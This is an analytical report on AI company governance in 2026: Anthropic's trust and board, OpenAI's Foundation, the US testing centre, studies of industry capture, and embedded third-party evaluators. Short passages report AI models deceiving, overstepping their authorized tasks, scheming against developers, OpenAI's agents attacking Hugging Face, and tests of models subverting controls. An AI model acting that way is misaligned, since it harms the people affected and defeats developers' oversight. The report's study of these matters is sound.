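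Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman over OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit form. In May 2026 a jury rejected the $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), which left the new structure in place. The jury only had to decide whether OpenAI and Altman were legally liable to Musk, so the verdict doesn't show whether the new structure will hold the company to its mission or whether the safety committee would stop a dangerous model.

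### How Anthropic's trust elects the board

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too is a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with enough stock can sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. The law lets directors give up some profit for safety but doesn't let the public force them to.

In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give directors a reason to use this freedom. At first the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and this was due to rise to three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, the trust owns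 a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, now four of seven directors. The share pays no dividends and carries no vote on most other matters.

The trustees may not directly own company stock. Anthropic says it wanted to insulate them from any financial interest so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder, by contrast, owns about 240 million shares, or about 1.4 per cent of the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that investors expected a $1.5 trillion valuation, at which each founder's stake would be worth about $21 billion. If a delay cut the company's value by 1 per cent, a trustee would lose nothing, while each founder would lose about $210 million, or about $40 million if they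 had already given away the 80 per cent they have pledged to charity.

The ban on stock doesn't cover later jobs. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The other trustees now know that such a job is possible, though his move doesn't prove leniency. Trustees also serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". A trustee who argued constantly with management could remain financially independent and still lose the seat. Banning trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave the trust would remove the incentive of a later job without changing the trust's powers.

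For part of 2026, the trust also lacked the board majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company's structure before the share sale, notes that one of the trust's directors resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. The board then had six members, three of them chosen by the trust, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat. Even if all the trustees meant well, the trust could therefore have lost an important vote simply because it was slow to appoint a director.

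### What the founders and employees can decide

The share sale gave the seven founders a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this would be the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra voting power, and that they wanted it partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders.

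The founders can use this share to choose the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect, and to approve or reject shareholder proposals. If a majority of the founders can't agree, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The arrangement ends once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Anthropic's founders and staff together may be able to overrule the trust, even though it fills four of the board's seven seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a TechCrunch article, one of the trust's four directors has a special "designated" status. If the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and let Anthropic's employees decide. KSL notes that Daniela Amodei, the company's president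 and co-founder, sits on that committee. On this account, the trust can fill only three seats without risking a staff vote, the founders fill three more, and the employees could decide the seventh.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, though only on limited questions. That vote may help if the trustees become careless or captured, and many employees may care a great deal about safety. But employees who own shares have the same reason to oppose a costly delay as OpenAI's staff did.

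Shareholders can also end the trust. 凤凰网 reports that this takes 85 per cent of ordinary shareholders, and that the trust can also choose to step down with the board's approval. The founders own about 10 per cent of the shares. If every share counted equally, investors who wanted to end the trust against the founders' wishes would need about 94 per cent of the remaining votes, which would be very hard to get, but reaching the threshold would be much easier with the founders' support. The structure therefore protects the trust well against outside investors, but less well if the company's own leaders side with them.

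The trust doesn't run the company day to day. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The trust receives advance notice of some major decisions, but its special share gives it no general right to vote on them, so it would normally have to act through the directors it elects. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires decisions about releasing a model to be left to the board.

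| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body with a public purpose | Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors it can choose | All | Four of seven, with a possible staff vote on one |
| Its financial stake in the company | 26% | None |
| Explicit power to halt a model | Yes, through its safety committee | None that Frazier found |
| Who can enforce its purpose from outside | Two state attorneys general | Mainly shareholders |

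Fortune describes a paper that compares the two designs and concludes that Anthropic's is better, although it doesn't remove the underlying conflict between mission and profit. The table gives some reasons to doubt that either is clearly better. Anthropic's trustees have less reason to protect the share price, but OpenAI's safety committee has clearer authority to act and the backing of public officials.

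### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The policy then in force required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the governance structure was meant to check decisions like this one.

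One reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest safeguards in its old policy were more than one company could achieve alone. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. According to TIME, Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

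Critics thought Anthropic had given up a safeguard when it became expensive. A statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and published on 18 November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. Mowshowitz finds some support for the main charge in the public filing, which he reads as a plan to use AI to improve AI, along with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

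The timing is the hardest part for Anthropic to defend. It already had serious competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when others have not paused. Anthropic can reply that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and that too few did. In that case, it changed the rule because circumstances had changed, which is the opposite of policy drift. Its critics would say the change is closer to bureaucratic drift, because the company moved away from its own stated purpose.

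### Whether pausing alone would have helped

Much of this dispute depends on what rivals would do if one company stopped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophe and a less careful rival adds 3.

| Situation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Both continue | 4.0% |
| The careful company pauses and the rival speeds up slightly | 3.5% |
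| The careful company pauses and the rival takes its customers, money and staff | 4.5% |
| The whole industry pauses | 0.5% |

A pause by the careful company removes 1 point of risk, so it helps unless it raises the rival's risk by more than 1 point. Anthropic's argument assumes the third row. Even then, if the pause had more than a one-in-eight chance of bringing about an industry-wide pause, its expected risk would be below the 4 per cent from both companies continuing. Nobody has measured how much a pause would raise a real rival's risk or how likely it is that others would follow, so Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would backfire is plausible but untested.

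The rows also point to different explanations. In the third row, honest directors with nothing to gain would refuse to pause alone, because a lone pause would make the world more dangerous. Dropping the promise would then be a reasonable response to a structural problem outside the company, not a governance failure. In the second row, a pause would help the public but lose the company business. Directors who refused to pause in order to protect that business would have failed in their duty, and competition would be an incentive-based explanation of that failure.

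A bad-actor explanation needs evidence that most people in the founders' position would have kept the promise. Calling Anthropic unsafe doesn't establish this, since its competitors might be just as unsafe. There is some evidence that others would not have kept the promise either. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its own safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

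Anthropic's history is also a rough replacement test. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns and designed a different governance structure. They faced the same competition and eventually concluded that they could not commit to stopping alone. This suggests that neither new people nor a new board is enough to remove the competitive pressure. But the test is imperfect because the founders may have brought OpenAI's assumptions with them, including the belief that a careful company should stay at the front of the race.

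Commercial commitments make a pause even more costly. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The company would still owe this rent if it stopped training or selling new models. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who want faster growth, but the company would still have to meet its lease obligations and could lose customers to a rival.

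A law that required every leading developer to pause at the same danger threshold would change these incentives without changing any company's board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic would slow down at the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort. Such a law would therefore test Anthropic's explanation. If the company supported a workable rule and obeyed it, that would suggest competition had been the main obstacle, while lobbying for exceptions would make its critics' account look stronger.

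### The model that OpenAI held back

Competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI also says stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

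OpenAI gave up a planned launch while its competitors were still releasing models. That is evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that a leading company will never delay a model for safety reasons. It is also a different kind of evidence from a published policy, because the company had to make a sacrifice.

The cost may have been fairly small, however. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Business customers also don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so commercial interest and safety may have favored the same decision. A harder test would be a popular, lucrative model with a danger that customers couldn't see.

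The decision is also weak evidence about the Foundation. It followed the company's own tests, and a management willing to hold back a model doesn't need a committee to force it. The replacement test also raises the question of whether OpenAI would have made the same decision with a different head of safety or a chief executive less willing to listen. If not, the public was relying on particular people rather than on the structure above them.

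### Claims with and without a real test

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit can remove a chief executive and make it last | Failed in 2023, under the old structure |
| OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release that management wants | Untested in public |
| OpenAI will delay a model after bad safety tests | It did so once, for a short time |
| Anthropic's trust can appoint directors | It has done so, for example with Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis |
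| The trust will use its majority against the founders when money is at stake | Untested in public |
| The trust can withstand pressure from public shareholders | Too early to tell, since trading began on 19 November 2026 |

The trust's appointments are the easiest part of its record to check, but they provide little evidence about its independence. Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment with praise from Daniela Amodei, and he may well be an excellent director. But a trust that always deferred to the founders and an independent trust that agreed with them might both have chosen him, so only a disagreement with the founders would show which kind of trust this is.

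Serious disagreements may be rare, and companies may settle most of them in private. Outsiders could learn more without waiting for a crisis if these bodies published their advice, including advice that management rejected. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, already sets aside two pages at the end for the trust's own commentary. If the trustees used those pages to say what they had asked the company to change and whether it had done so, outsiders could begin to judge how much influence the trustees have.

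## The US government's AI testing centre

The US government has a small office that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust, it works from outside the companies that build them, and it can test a company's model only if the company agrees. The office has had three names since 2023, and in 2026 it lost two directors and largely stopped publishing its model assessments.

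### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. MeriTalk notes that the office survived the change of president with a new name and mission statement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. By October 2026 the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

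In his statement, Lutnick gave the centre the job of testing AI models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He also asked it to look for hidden flaws in foreign models and help industry write voluntary standards. But in the same statement he made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government and asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

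An office that defends an industry abroad while testing its products at home has a conflict like the one at the Minerals Management Service, where the main danger came from leasing and safety staff working closely together. Lutnick didn't say in his statement how the centre should divide its staff.

### Testing by agreement

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that no statute sets out the centre's duties and that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on its findings. The centre gets access to models through voluntary agreements, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and that the centre renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's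 policies. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new agreements from its website without explaining why.

The agreements let the centre examine models before release, but they don't make it a regulator. A company can't sell a new drug in the US without the FDA's approval, whereas it can release an AI model that the centre has never seen.

Congress may give the centre a firmer legal basis. According to Roll Call (2026), the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would write the centre into law, rename it again and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An earlier draft of a larger bill would have authorised $100 million. Transformer reports that some lawmakers tried to get closer to that figure, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. Moe argued that an agency's opponents often design it to be weak, but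 here a budget rule seems to explain much of the low funding.

The bill would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But it would mostly let the centre continue what it already does, so companies could still refuse a test. The larger draft would have required leading companies to hire an auditor licensed by the centre, though not to follow the auditor's advice.

### The 30-day window

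The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, created a second route for government testing. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". This depends on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

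The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than the public release that some reports cited. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer who hands over a model two days before the release to partners is still within the order's terms.

How long testers have access to a model could matter a great deal. Suppose a team has a 5 per cent chance each day of finding the model's most dangerous flaw. It would have a 79 per cent chance of finding the flaw within 30 days, but only a 40 per cent chance within ten days and 23 per cent within five. If testers could divide the work perfectly, a team three times as large would do as well in ten days as the small team does in 30. Short access is therefore a bigger problem for an office with few staff.

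The executive order doesn't let testers extend the window or stop a release, whereas an FDA reviewer who runs out of time can at least reject the drug. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal et al., 2026) gives a range of views. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser, calls the order promising but warns that it depends on companies' goodwill. Raul Brens Jr. points out that the government took about two months to coordinate its response to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find weaknesses in much of the world's software, and asks whether 30 days is long enough. Kit Conklin thinks a voluntary framework is far better than licensing because it lets the government study the risks without slowing American companies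 in their competition with China.

The order also moves some of the centre's work to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, whose director decides which models are covered, using a classified set of tests. The order mentions NIST's director only as someone to consult and doesn't name the centre. Tess deBlanc-Knowles observes that the centre had previously led this kind of evaluation, so companies may not know which agency to work with.

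The White House finished the framework by early August but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret. This weakens a voluntary system because a company can stay out with little risk of seeming to have something to hide when outsiders don't know which companies submitted their models or how they did.

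Companies may still feel pressure to cooperate, because the government has other powers. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, says in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with. A company that fears this may submit a model it could legally withhold.

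### Money, directors and publications

An Associated Press investigation in November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its first director of 2026 lost the job within days, and the second resigned after a few months.

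Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding higher, at about $15 million, because it also counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. On that basis, the British institute still has almost six times as much money, rather than eight times.

The centre still publishes some work, but its own public findings about particular models seem to have nearly disappeared. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Yet in July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's news page also lists newer guidance from the centre on responding to incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.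 FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale released a test of chemical risks that it had developed through a partnership with the centre.

The Associated Press also reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to that report, Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on unnamed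 sources, and Reuters was describing a planned move.

### Weak foundations, political control or better coordination

A structural explanation for the centre's troubles is that it has little money, no statutory basis and no power to make anyone act on its findings, so even excellent testers would have little effect. Transformer's account of the decision to block Mythos and Fable supports this. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before the model went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests apparently had little influence on it.

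A second explanation is that officials wanted to control what the centre said. The best evidence for this is the order to stop publishing. Unlike a reward, an order binds even a director who would gain nothing from silence. By the definitions used here, the centre's silence is structural because it results from its superiors' power over it. That does not explain why they used the power, and their reasons could be political, commercial or related to security.

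Security is sometimes a reasonable motive. A detailed report on how well a model attacks computer networks might help criminals choose their tools. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted the need to protect such information when he asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026).

But security doesn't explain all the missing findings. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) points out that the centre was supposed to study these under Trump's own AI plan. Such findings would reveal few secrets about cyberattacks, and hiding them wouldn't help American AI companies, which would presumably welcome bad publicity for a Chinese rival. The stated reason for the pause has also become less convincing,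 because the framework was ready in August and the Associated Press found the centre still silent in November.

Critics also worry that the White House might soften the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Trump gave them some reason to worry in May, when he postponed an earlier version of the executive order because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. But industry influence alone doesn't easily explain other facts. The same administration blocked Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which a company trying to weaken it would be unlikely to do. OpenAI's request doesn't prove that the centre is independent, though, because the company could still benefit from a friendly federal tester, for example if customers took the centre's tests as a mark of approval.

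The evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. A critic would need to show that companies tried to silence the centre and succeeded, but the evidence so far points to government officials. Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes, but the centre has no statute to infer it from.

Defenders of the new arrangement argue that working closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The Mythos episode gives this argument some support, because the centre had relevant results but too little access to the people deciding.

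Closeness to the White House would make the centre a better-placed adviser, but an oversight body also has to report findings its superiors would rather not hear. An informal arrangement is especially risky because an official could telephone a tester and ask them to drop a warning, and there may be no record of the request. The White House could avoid this problem and still get most of the benefits of coordination by putting the reporting line in writing and letting the centre keep a dated copy of each assessment. Auditors could then compare what the testers wrote with what officials later announced.

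This evidence concerns the centre's independence and influence. It doesn't show that the centre missed or hid a dangerous model. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, but outsiders can't judge the quality of those tests because they never see the results.

### Changing the directors

The change of directors is a rough replacement test. The first choice for director in 2026 was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Khanna's letter says the administration ousted Burns after four days, and that many people blamed its hostility towards Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from sources familiar with the matter, in which the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of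 joining.

That person was Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head. According to ExecutiveGov, a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. In July, officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but by November they had not. The delay makes an orderly handover look less likely, though it could also mean good candidates didn't want the job.

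The centre's main problems continued through these changes of director. The order to stop publishing came under Fall, and the centre still wasn't publishing under Raman. It had no statute and little money under every director. This counts against blaming any one of them. Testing also seems to have continued whoever was in charge, which suggests that it depends more on the technical staff and on companies' cooperation than on the director.

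The test is weak, however. Burns had no time to do anything, Fall had little, and Raman was also running the whole of NIST. All three answered to the same administration, so replacing them left in place the people who had ordered the pause. A better test would be a different White House with the same rules and budget. If publication resumed, that would suggest the cause was the current officials' aims. A later president could still silence the centre again, because the power to do so would remain.

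Fixed terms might protect a director from dismissal, but the director could still receive an order not to publish. A statute requiring the centre to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details, would address this problem more directly.

The centre's technical staff may also have reasons to think about their next job. In July, Transformer identified Paul Christiano as the centre's head of AI safety, and two months later he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His move shows testers that a company's own oversight body may one day offer them a position. Like Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to the company, it isn't evidence of leniency, and the Foundation may well be safer with Christiano on its board.

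### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work for the British government. Like the American centre, it has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer judges that it has more influence. It contributes to the work of British regulators and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. The technical documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American centre found.

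The two institutes therefore make it hard to blame the American centre's weakness on its lack of regulatory powers alone. They also weaken the idea that distance from politicians is essential, since AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI has had temporary leadership too. A former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

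AISI also has more than three times the staff and several times the money of the American centre. More testers would find more weaknesses, whatever their relations with politicians. Britain may also find it easier to scrutinise these companies because most are American, so a harsh finding threatens fewer British jobs and investors. With only two institutes that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from money and how much from political support.

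The count of weaknesses in company documents isn't a fair measure of the two institutes' skill, either, because the American centre may have told a company or the NSA about a flaw that nobody made public. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 would be a better basis for comparison if the institutes had tested the model separately and published both sets of results.

Congress could test the effect of money by raising the American centre's budget to the British level without changing its legal position. Transformer doubts that this would be enough, because the centre would still lack the authority to do its job. The centre would probably find more flaws, but the Mythos decision suggests that officials could keep ignoring them.

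### Interviews about industry influence

Researchers have also asked whether AI companies influence the rules themselves. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February of that year with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They invited nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that the experts most often considered important.

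| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
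| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none at all, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One doubted that regulation would make it much harder for competitors to enter the market, since a single training run could already cost a billion dollars.

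Some of the influence the experts described was subtle. Companies had published their own safety policies and signed voluntary commitments, and several experts worried that these would become the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staff member said companies liked to argue over technical details because they knew far more about them than officials did. Shapiro makes a similar point about agencies that depend on firms for information. This gap in knowledge is a good reason for a government to employ its own testers.

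Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against assuming that it had. Their study doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, and they don't claim that it does. The experts named 14 goals for regulation, so the study offers no single account of the public interest from which policy could have moved away. It gives good evidence that companies were trying to influence policy, but little evidence that they had changed it. The counts show how many experts thought a channel mattered. The interviewer had first shown them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers.

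None of the experts thought companies were seeking capture by influencing how governing institutions were designed. But they spoke before the Trump administration renamed the American centre, told it to stop publishing and planned to move its officials, so their answers can't show whether industry had a part in those decisions.

### Counting capture in news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that they associate with capture and looked for them in 100 news articles.

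| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions, economic threats to governments |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | The revolving door, officials with stakes in companies |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through a monopoly, enlisting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting laws, retaliation, bribery |
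| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its risks |

The first 25 articles came from the researchers' own collection. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around international AI summits and negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately and recorded any mechanisms they saw. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final list of 249 instances. Only 11 of the 100 articles contained none.

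The two readers had often disagreed at first, recording exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but it can also hide how much the results depend on judgement. A different pair of readers might have reached a quite different total.

The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. For the revolving door, the figures were 24 per cent and 5 per cent. The combined total is therefore a poor measure of how common these practices are. Even the Reuters sample reflects what journalists chose to report, and private influence is hard to report on.

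Many items on the list would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without changing any regulation. The list also includes governments that adopt industry's framing of an issue, which officials might do because they have considered the arguments and agree. A study that counts lawbreaking, persuasion and agreement as mechanisms of capture will find them in almost any article about a large industry and its regulators. Noll raised a similar objection to the work of Stigler and his followers.

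Birhane and colleagues say that their results can't show whether these mechanisms affected regulation. Yet they conclude that their findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and call on policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. The first statement is the accurate one, because the counts don't show that companies turned any particular rule away from the public interest. Their list is still useful for deciding what to investigate.

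Research on a single rule could come much closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard. In an interview with Wei and colleagues, one expert described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Researchers could compare successive drafts of the Act with what companies asked for and when. They would also have to explain why the original threshold served the public better, since a company can be right that a rule covers too many models.

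## Independent evaluators of AI companies

Third-party evaluators test a developer's models or safeguards and are separate from both the developer and the government. In 2026 they published detailed criticism of a leading AI company, while the US testing centre published very little. But evaluators have no legal powers and can get internal access to a company only on terms it accepts.

### What evaluators test

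METR, a nonprofit, measures how much work AI models can do on their own and reviews companies' claims about risk. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. In December 2024 it reported that several of six leading models could scheme when testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal (*Scheming research*). Transluce, another nonprofit, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation and builds tools for examining it.

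OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged tests of scheming, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and long tasks without supervision. But until recently evaluators often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, which testing the model alone cannot check. Apollo's example is an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. The argument is sound, though Apollo stood to gain from it because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator,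 one that works inside the developer.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

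On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

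Transluce set out its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
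| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether it considers the redactions justified | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

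Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI also approves each member of the Transluce team and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because Apollo's main argument for embedding is that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, but if it found a severe problem there, it could not tell the public. It will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and it can take disputes there too. The committee will therefore have information that does not come from OpenAI's managers.

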